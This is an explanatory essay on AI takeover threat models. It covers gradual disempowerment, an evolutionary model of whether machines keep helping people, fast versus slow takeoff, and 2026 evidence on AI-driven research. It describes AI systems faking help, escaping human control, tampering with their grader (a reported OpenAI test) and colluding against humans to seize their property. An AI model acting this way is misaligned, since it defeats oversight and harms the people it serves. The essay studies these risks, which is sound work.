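Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder ending in which people stay rich but stop mattering. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider reach than before but which are marginal in the countries around them. They quote Andrew Critch, a co-author of the starvation story, who put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%, on top of other dangers from AI. This is a personal estimate, and most of the disagreement is about the steps that lead to it.

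History fits the first step only roughly. Slave economies depended completely on the labour of slaves, but owners treated them terribly because they could force them to work. Being needed protects people only when they can refuse to work. Rich democracies, however, spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, so votes and affection can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Machines that ran the economy may have less reason to support such people, because they would have no elderly parents and might never retire.

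### Owners, voters and loyal advisers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could not supervise the machines closely, even if they still owned them and could tell them what to do. Hanson's shareholders face the same difficulty. A shareholder would still notice if her dividend stopped, but she would need a court or a government to get it back.

Voters could act earlier by requiring human approval for important decisions, limiting what AI systems may own and taxing the profits. Kulveit and colleagues recommend studying all of these measures but expect them to delay the problem rather than solve it. The more a rule costs, the more reason companies have to get around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it grow faster. If a cautious country grows at 3% a year and its reckless neighbour at 5%, and they start equal, the cautious one will have a little over half its neighbour's output after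 thirty years. That gap is dangerous if the neighbour is hostile.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people who lose their work and status to organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Many workers displaced by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls both its economy and public debate.

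The Luddites failed to stop the spread of machines. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but the studios still needed their scripts. Strikes rely on employers needing workers, and automation removes that need, so this kind of resistance has its best chance early. Jedlička's point about countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of human influence as global and permanent, but a few large regions that kept people in charge could prevent that if they could defend themselves.

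Another hope is that developers will learn to make AI loyal, so that everyone could ask an AI adviser whether things are going badly and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues like part of this idea and suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with machine competitors, but they don't think loyalty is enough. Suppose the manager of a shipping company asks her adviser whether to replace her last human planners. It truthfully tells her that people would be better off if every firm kept its planners, but that her firm will fail if it alone keeps them, so she replaces them.

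AI advisers might do more good by helping rivals reach an agreement. They could negotiate a rule for the whole industry and check that everyone obeys it, much faster than human diplomats could. But companies and governments would have advisers too, and theirs would have far more computing power than a pensioner's would.

### Butler's conjecture

Machines might have a reason to treat people well as long as they needed them. The English writer Samuel Butler suggested this in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He expected machines to become the superior race and people to become their horses and dogs. He thought machines would be kind masters because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he added that this dependence would end if machines developed reproductive organs, which he found hard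 to imagine.

Butler may not have found the idea very comforting. He ends his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), it is other people who hope the machines will be kind, and the danger is their willingness to accept such a future.

His comparison with farm animals also undermines his argument. Farmers depend on chickens, but giving chickens more room raises the cost of each egg, and the chickens can't reward the farmer. Unless customers pay extra, the farm with the smallest cages grows fastest. Kulveit and colleagues compare powerless people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

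### Copies that fail together

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's conjecture with a mathematical model of evolution. The machines in the model don't have to feel kindness or plan ahead. The paper examines which behaviours would spread if a machine's behaviour affected how many copies it left.

The individual in Lo and Zhao's model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A lineage is a group of instances that inherit the same policy, such as a family of AI models from one training recipe. In each training cycle, which lasts three months to a year, every instance takes one of two actions. It can take action *a*, which they call aligned, and spend some of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work. Or it can take action *b*, which they call self-directed, and spend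 everything on making more copies.

Copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026, and a flaw in their shared model could have disabled every one. After such a failure, people help decide which copies to restore. If they favour the copies that helped them, helping people now improves a copy's chance of being restored later.

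Desert plants face a similar tradeoff. If all of a plant's seeds sprout after the first rain, a drought can kill every seedling. If some seeds stay dormant, the plant's line grows less in good years but is more likely to survive bad ones.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a cycle brings a shared failure (state ω = 1) instead of a normal cycle (state ω = 2) |
| *m* | Copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle |
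| *c* | Fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up to help people |
| f_A | Aligned share: the inherited chance that an instance takes the aligned action |
| h_A | Copies an instance leaves after a failure through the lineage's own repairs |
| h_H | Extra copies it leaves after a failure if humans restore it |
| *s* | Targeting accuracy: the chance that humans support an aligned instance. They support a self-directed one with chance 1 − *s* |
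| *r* | 2*s* − 1, which is 1 for perfect targeting and 0 for random support |
| *B* | Reward that humans give a supported instance in a normal cycle, as a fraction of *m* |
| *M* | Training cycles in one human generation, about 25 to 120 |

These determine how many copies an instance leaves on average.

| | Shared failure | Normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | x_a1 = *s* × h_H + h_A | x_a2 = *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
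| Self-directed | x_b1 = (1 − *s*) × h_H + h_A | x_b2 = *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

Let N_A,k be the size of a lineage in cycle *k*, and ω_k the state of that cycle. The lineage then multiplies by a growth factor *g*, which is the average of the two entries in the column for that state, weighted by f_A and 1 − f_A. Because these factors multiply over time, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

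I_A = *p* × ln(g_1) + (1 − *p*) × ln(g_2)

Lo and Zhao write f_A∗ for the aligned share that maximizes I_A. Their method comes from earlier work by Brennan and Lo, who use *f* for any organism's inherited chance of taking action *a*, x_a and x_b for the offspring of each action, N_t(*f*) for the number of individuals of that type in generation *t*, and I_p(*f*) for their growth rate.

### A fiftieth and a tenth

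Suppose failures happen in one cycle out of fifty (*p* = 0.02), helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.10), and people always know which instances helped (*s* = 1). People restore instances after failures but give no rewards at other times (*B* = 0). The table compares lineages after 49 normal cycles and one failure, with h_H = 1. A self-directed lineage would reach a size of 1 if there were no failure.

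| Aligned share | Size if machines cannot repair themselves | Size if their own repairs are a quarter as good as human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.061 | 0.214 |
| 20% | 0.074 | 0.167 |
| 40% | 0.054 | 0.088 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 0.007 |

A machine lineage that depends entirely on people does best by helping them a fifth of the time. The first failure wipes out a lineage that never helps, and one that always helps grows too slowly in the 49 cycles without a failure. Once machines can repair themselves a quarter as well as people could, the lineage that never helps is the largest.

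To find the best share exactly, set the slope of I_A to zero. A little more helping must then gain as much from failures as it loses in normal cycles:

0.02 × h_H ÷ (h_A + f_A × h_H) = 0.98 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.10 × f_A)

Solving for f_A gives:

f_A∗ = 0.2 − 0.98 × (h_A ÷ h_H)

The 0.2 is *p* ÷ *c*, the chance of a failure divided by the cost of helping. The share falls as machines get better at repairing themselves, and reaches zero when their repair capacity is about 20% of people's. Machines could therefore lose any evolutionary reason to help people while people were still about five times better at repairing them.

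Mistakes by people lower the share further. With no rewards, the general formula is:

f_A∗ = *p* ÷ *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) ÷ *r* − (1 − *p*)(h_A ÷ h_H) ÷ *r*

The share is zero if this value is negative and one if it exceeds one. In the example, even machines that cannot repair themselves have no reason to help unless people judge correctly more than about 85.5% of the time. If people restore machines at random, machines never gain by helping, however much they need people. Butler was therefore right that dependence could lead machines to treat people kindly, but people would also have to be good at telling which machines had been kind.

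If people could pay aligned instances at least enough to make up for the output they lose by helping, which is a tenth of normal output in the example, selection would favour machines that always helped, even if they could repair themselves perfectly. But the total payments would grow with the number of machines, and people whose labour nobody wanted would have to fund them from property or taxes.

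### How much help people need to survive

Machines might help people a little and still crowd them out. Lo and Zhao therefore add an equation for human numbers. Let N_H and N_A be the human and AI populations, and let ν = N_A ÷ N_H be the number of AI instances per person. The growth rate of the human population in one generation is:

I_H = γ_H + Λ(ν) × [f_A × β₊ − (1 − f_A) × β₋]

Here γ_H is how fast people would increase without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Λ(ν) is people's exposure to AI, which is zero when there are no machines and rises as they become more numerous. It approaches a ceiling called Λ_∞, which may be infinite. People can survive alongside an ever-growing machine population if the aligned share is above:

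f_req = (β₋ − γ_H ÷ Λ_∞) ÷ (β₊ + β₋)

This is the coexistence threshold. Suppose it is 0.10. In the example with perfect targeting, machines' own repair capacity must stay below about 10% of human repair capacity, since 0.2 − 0.98 × 0.102 is about 0.10. If it is between 10% and 20%, machines still help people, but not enough to keep them alive. Even if machines cannot repair themselves at all, people now have to judge correctly about 91.5% of the time.

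A threshold of 0.10 is generous. If exposure has no ceiling, that threshold implies that aligned activity does nine times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm. If the two were equally strong, people would need an aligned share of 0.5, but selection never produces a share above 0.2 in this example.

People die out below the threshold only if machines can also outgrow them without human repairs. Lo and Zhao write the machines' unaided growth rate per cycle as γ_A = *p* × ln(h_A) + (1 − *p*) × ln(*m*). They require *M* × γ_A to exceed γ_H, which is easy to satisfy when *M* is large. With *m* = 1.5 and h_A = 0.15, an unaided machine population grows by about 43% per cycle.

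In the model, machines that cannot repair themselves at all can't drive people to extinction. With fewer people to restore machines, each failure does more damage, and the machine population shrinks until the human population recovers. Butler's condition about reproductive organs matters here because machines that depend completely on people can last only if enough people survive.

Chance can decide the outcome in intermediate cases. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with human repair capacity rising and falling with the human population. In one run, five early failures held the machines back long enough for people to multiply and make helping worthwhile. In another, with only one early failure, the human population declined towards zero. Machines' aligned share rose above the survival threshold within ten human generations in 52% of the runs.

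### How the dependence wears away

Machines can become less dependent on people just by growing in number, even without better technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, a growing machine population has to share it. Suppose each instance can initially do 1% as much repair on itself as people do on it. Each time the population doubles, each instance's share of human repairs halves, so self-repair rises to 2% of that share, then 4%. After roughly a twentyfold increase in population, it reaches 20%, and selection favours machines that give people no help at all. A population that grows by half in each cycle gets there in about eight cycles, or two to eight years. Some repairs don't have to be shared out this way, because a single software patch can fix every copy.

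Later failures may shrink the machine population and make helping worthwhile again. But Lo and Zhao find that the loss becomes permanent if machines can keep growing without human repairs.

Machines may also devote resources to repairing themselves. In the example, an instance uses a tenth of its resources to serve people and receives one full restoration in return. If it could get the same protection with a twentieth of its resources, for instance by building backup data centres, selection would favour doing that and no longer serving people. Helping people stays worthwhile until self-repair provides the same protection with fewer resources, and then the aligned share drops straight to zero.

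People can also undermine the arrangement. Checking which machines have been helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits when machines behave well. Lo and Zhao imagine some people who check carefully and others who support machines at random. If both groups benefit equally, the careless do better because they skip the effort, and careful people gradually disappear. Checking can survive if careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people check. In the example, where machines cannot repair themselves, more than 71% of people must check perfectly before machines have any reason to help.

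Societies often solve this familiar problem without waiting for careful people to have more children. Cities, for example, use taxes to pay restaurant inspectors so that diners don't each have to inspect the kitchen. A public agency could test machines in the same way, though Kulveit and colleagues would point out that people would then depend on the agency.

Such an agency could also punish bad machines by limiting how many copies they may make, but Lo and Zhao find that harsher punishment is not always better. In one example, a machine loses 10% by helping, 15% by faking help and 20% by escaping human control, and a tenth of all judgements are wrong. Honest help wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a machine's copies. With a harsher penalty, an honest machine loses so much from mistaken judgements that faking becomes the safer choice. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test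 at OpenAI in which around 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with their grader.

To punish machines, people must also be able to manage without them. In a separate version of the model, staying independent reduces people's offspring by some fraction, but only independent people have children when AI fails. If the reduction is 30% and AI fails in 6% of human generations, selection favours a population in which 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 20% of people are independent. As machines become more reliable, that share shrinks and human control weakens. Lo and Zhao compare this with gradual disempowerment because nobody decides to give up control.

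### A world without borders

The model's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. A shared failure destroys every copy that nobody restores, and Lo and Zhao have no record of such failures from which to estimate *p*. When they tried 400,000 combinations of values across wide ranges, with machines that could not repair themselves, the aligned share exceeded the survival threshold in only 2.4% of the combinations. With rewards worth 20% of a machine's normal output, this rose to 36.4%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows which values are realistic.

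Evolution may also be too slow to determine the outcome of a transition that takes decades. In simulations with 50 training cycles per human generation, machine populations took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to get close to the favoured share. Bad behaviour can spread faster when helping brings machines no benefit. If helping puts machines at a 5% disadvantage in each training cycle and people support machines at random, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed machines falls by about 92% in one human generation. Companies' choices about which machines to train next could speed up or reverse either process, but the evolutionary model does not include them.

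Lo and Zhao assume that instances in a lineage act independently. If all of them always took the same action, a lineage could no longer mix helping with not helping, and selection would favour either constant help or none. Lo and Zhao also don't consider machines that figure out how people select them and plan around it.

The model also omits territory and property. People and machines share one world, and people cannot retreat behind a border, collect rent or own part of what the machines produce. Their exposure to machines rises as the machines multiply.

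The equation for human growth nevertheless shows how a territory could help people survive. Suppose the human population would grow at a rate of 0.10 per generation on its own, and each unit of exposure to entirely self-directed machines reduces that rate by 0.02. People then survive as long as their exposure stays below 5, even if the machines never help them. A border that machines respected or a law that reserved farmland for people could keep exposure below that level, but either would need an enforcer.

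## Why fast-takeoff accounts expect no division

Writers who expect a fast takeoff think one machine system will grow stronger than everyone else combined before anyone can respond. No one could then enforce a border or a property law against it, so humans would have only what it left them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the basic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building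 such a machine soon.

The explosion does not follow from the definition alone. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one of 150, which designs one of 175, which designs one of 187.5. If each gain continues to be half the previous one, every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 200. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good. Gains may shrink because ideas get harder to find, or because the machines run short of something they need for research.

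Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates the two sides of this contest. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his relation as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, optimisation power grows only as fast as they add staff and equipment. Once the system does most of the work itself, its own intelligence adds to optimisation power.

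Suppose that doubling the system's intelligence then doubles the optimisation power. If recalcitrance doubles too, the system gains the same number of points each year, and nothing explodes. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. For growth to run away, optimisation power has to rise more than in proportion to intelligence, or recalcitrance has to fall. With *I* for intelligence and *k* for a constant, a common way to write this is:

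d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*r*

The percentage growth rate falls if *r* is below 1 and rises if *r* is above 1. In the model, any *r* above 1 makes intelligence infinite by a definite date, though a real system would run into some limit first.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a condition that is hidden in this equation. Designing, training and testing each new generation of systems takes time. If every generation takes six months, only twenty fit into ten years, so growth can be very fast but cannot reach infinity by any date. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. The paper predicts that the fastest growth will end when developers or machines can no longer shorten the cycle.

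### The narrow keyhole

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks gradual growth is unlikely once machines improve themselves. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, he compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns steady growth into compound growth. He argues that when a chain of such processes feeds back on itself, it should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", meaning accelerate explosively. A slow takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He thinks people expect one only because human history has always moved at a human pace.

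Readers objected that he could not both rule out a six-month or ten-year takeoff and say that nobody could calculate its course. One pointed out that people would do the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for many years, and that even afterwards the AI would rely on the human economy for parts.

The range of conditions that allow a gradual transition is also wider than it sounds. Suppose *r* is 1.1 and intelligence initially grows at 10% a year. Under the equation, intelligence becomes infinite after a hundred years, but growth is still only 20% a year at the halfway point. People living through the first fifty years would call the change gradual. If intelligence initially doubled every year, it would become infinite after about fourteen years. How long the gradual period lasts therefore depends on the initial growth rate as well as the strength of the feedback.

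*Superintelligence 6* argues that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is weak. Part of his case is that AI might be easy to improve because of an "overhang", such as plentiful computers that better software could use, or a huge store of writing that a machine could draw on once it could read. According to the guide, these advantages seem mostly used up and would help only once. His argument then depends on an enormous rise in optimisation power.

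### What a lead is worth

Even a dramatic explosion would not produce a single winner if everyone went through it together. Whether one project can dominate depends on how far ahead it is compared with how fast capability doubles:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1.01 times | 1.09 times | 1.19 times |
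| Year | 1.06 times | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| Four months | 1.19 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Suppose a project is a year ahead of nine equal rivals. If capability doubles every four years, the leader has about 12% of the total capability and has to coexist with the others, but if it doubles every month, the leader has 99.8%. If a spy takes six months to bring the leader's methods to a rival, the rival nearly closes the gap in the first case. In the second, the leader has improved those methods 64-fold by the time the rival gets them.

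The leader's proportional advantage stays constant if the doubling time is steady, and grows if the doubling time shortens. For example, two projects might both follow the equation above with *r* = 2, one starting at 1.1 and the other at 1.0, with the second initially growing at 10% a year. They would reach 2.4 and 2 after five years, 9.2 and 5 after eight, and 110 and 10 after nine. The gap would widen this much even though the second project made no mistakes and stayed about eleven months behind throughout.

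Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. A project with such a lead could prevent rivals from catching up and so become a singleton, the single decision-maker at the global level. Humans would then get almost nothing from ordinary bargaining. In Fearon's model of war, a machine that had a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose 0.1% of the value at stake by fighting would never concede more than 0.2% of that value.

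Capability is only part of power, though the sums treat the two as the same. A laboratory whose software is 4,096 times better still needs factories, weapons or people's cooperation. If those take years to acquire, rivals and governments have years to interfere. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find much quicker ways to gain power, and much of the disagreement about decisive leads is about whether it could.

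In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that one mind could be more powerful than all others without killing people or telling them what to do. People who expect a singleton therefore focus on giving it good goals, since nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a plan to align the singleton and slow the race between developers so that alignment research can catch up. It notes that the leading Western laboratories largely seem to have adopted this plan, which it calls "highly fraught with risk". It considers an alternative in which a fairly stable population of AIs both compete and cooperate.

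### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson argued the other side in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools. It sells almost nothing, keeps its best inventions to itself, and plans to continue in secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

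Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up their own improvement. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to build better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen modern software.

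Yudkowsky replied that the difference was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own machinery. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking changes the system making the improvements. Hanson did not see why AIs would gain more from past success than human teams with tools do.

History partly supports both the expectation that one competitor takes everything and the expectation that gains spread. Hanson himself noted that the form of life all known species belong to seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. The winners in farming and industry shared far more, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. He argued that conditions such as leaks, shared standards and firms buying from one another keep the best competitor close to the rest. The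 gap widens when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins make the next one easier.

AI companies today fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's in most of these ways. They buy similar chips from the same few suppliers, build on published methods and hire one another's researchers. Automated research could change that, because AI researchers would stay on their company's computers instead of taking years of small insights to a rival, as human researchers do when they change jobs. One company might then get the thousands of insights from thousands of copies of its AI researchers, which would give it the large community that Engelbart lacked.

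### Machines that settle with each other

If Hanson is right and no project pulls away, several powerful machines will exist at once, and humans might hope to survive as one owner among many. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They say it is hard to tell whether one AI will dominate, but think that several AIs could agree to respect one another's property and leave humans out.

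Anyone who owned a large share of the world but had no force of their own would be a tempting target. Suppose humans own 40% of everything and three equally strong machines own 20% each. If the machines divided the human share equally, each would increase its wealth by two-thirds without having to fight an equal.

Hanson and *The case for AI property rights* both argue that if machines stole from humans, each machine would fear being robbed next. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he will rob his neighbours. Machines could likewise steal from humans and still deal honestly with each other.

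People who expect a fast takeoff also think machines will have ways to build trust that humans lack. If two AIs found it too hard to inspect each other's minds, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent them. Humans could watch the construction, but they would not be clever enough to tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

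Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. It is a safe guess that the humans will soon be running the city, though nobody can predict how the arrangement will end.

The mouse city is a strong argument against relying on law alone, but a weaker one against a plan like Christiano's, in which many of the machines are loyal, because mice did not train the humans or choose what they would want. The egg thief's neighbours are also roughly his equals, whereas AIs will differ enormously in ability. A system two years out of date might be closer to the humans' position than to the newest machine's, and would have its own reasons to support a law protecting the weak. Such systems would help only if they were strong enough together to affect the outcome.

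If a coalition of this kind formed, it could act as a singleton even if its members had developed slowly. A long transition gives people more time to notice and break up such agreements between machines, but it also gives the machines more time to make them.

### How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI already does part of the work of improving AI, so researchers can now try to measure the strength of this feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates of the yearly gain are 2.5-fold (for the largest training runs), 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

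Methods improve 3-fold a year and computing power grows 4.5-fold, so their product, which researchers call effective compute, grows about 13.5-fold a year. A one-year lead is therefore a large advantage in training but a smaller one in ability. It comes to about 17 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale, and a three-month lead comes to about 4. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

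If effective compute grew three times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth about 13 points, most of the gap between those two models. In August 2025 the median expert in a forecasting study gave a 20% chance of such a speedup by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%.

The laboratories' own figures show AI taking on more of the research:

- Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. A wider METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
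- Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

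None of these figures shows by itself that progress will accelerate, since AI could do all the research and still face ideas that get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues therefore derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if people added no more researchers or computers. Three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × research gained per point on the index × points gained from better methods > 1

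They put the return to research at 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third number at 6.5, so a 10% improvement in methods adds about 0.6 points. The condition is then met if each extra point makes research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below that threshold.

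At 9%, a 10% improvement in methods eventually leads to a further improvement of about 5.5%, then 3.1%, then 1.7%, and the total improvement levels off at about 24%. The loop therefore adds to progress but fades without outside help. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Anthropic's researchers would have had to become almost twelve times as productive, rather than four times.

This is the best evidence so far that a fast takeoff has not begun, but the margin is smaller than it looks. If methods improve 10-fold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. The METR survey's upper figure, a twofold gain over the same 16 points, is about 4% per point, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining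 acceleration in the near future.

Several bottlenecks could make it hard for one machine to race ahead on the computers it already has. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work besides final training runs, and even smarter researchers may have to wait for chips. Many recent improvements in method also work best in very large training runs, so a project would have to buy more hardware to benefit fully from them.

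Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose a training process spends half its computing power on each of two steps, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second step no longer needed any computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. The machines might likewise improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at running a business or a war.

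### Observations that would separate the accounts

Fast and gradual accounts agree on much of what has happened so far, so steady progress is not strong evidence for either. They differ more on what will happen as AI takes over research.

| What to watch | If a fast takeoff is coming | If the transition stays gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Research gained per point on the Epoch index | Passes about 15% and keeps rising | Levels off as chips, data or good judgement run short |
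| Progress at a laboratory whose computing power stays flat | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Time between generations of models | Keeps shrinking | Stops shrinking because training and experiments take time |
| Gap in ability between the leader and its rivals | Widens, even if rivals stay the same number of months behind | Stays small as methods leak and rivals catch up |
| What the leader does with its best model | Keeps it for its own research, as UberTool would | Sells access, because it needs the money for chips |

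The last row is the weakest, because a company might also hold back a model that it thought was dangerous.

Growth in world output that met Christiano's four-year test would show that the takeoff had been slow. But ordinary growth would not refute Yudkowsky, because he expects the economy to look fairly normal until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone.

A slow result in every row would not settle whether machines would join together against people. The OpenAI agents that worked on fooling their grader in 2026 all came from one company, so they are weak evidence of how rival companies' machines would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much stronger evidence if AI systems from two competing companies made and kept a bargain that neither company had authorised.
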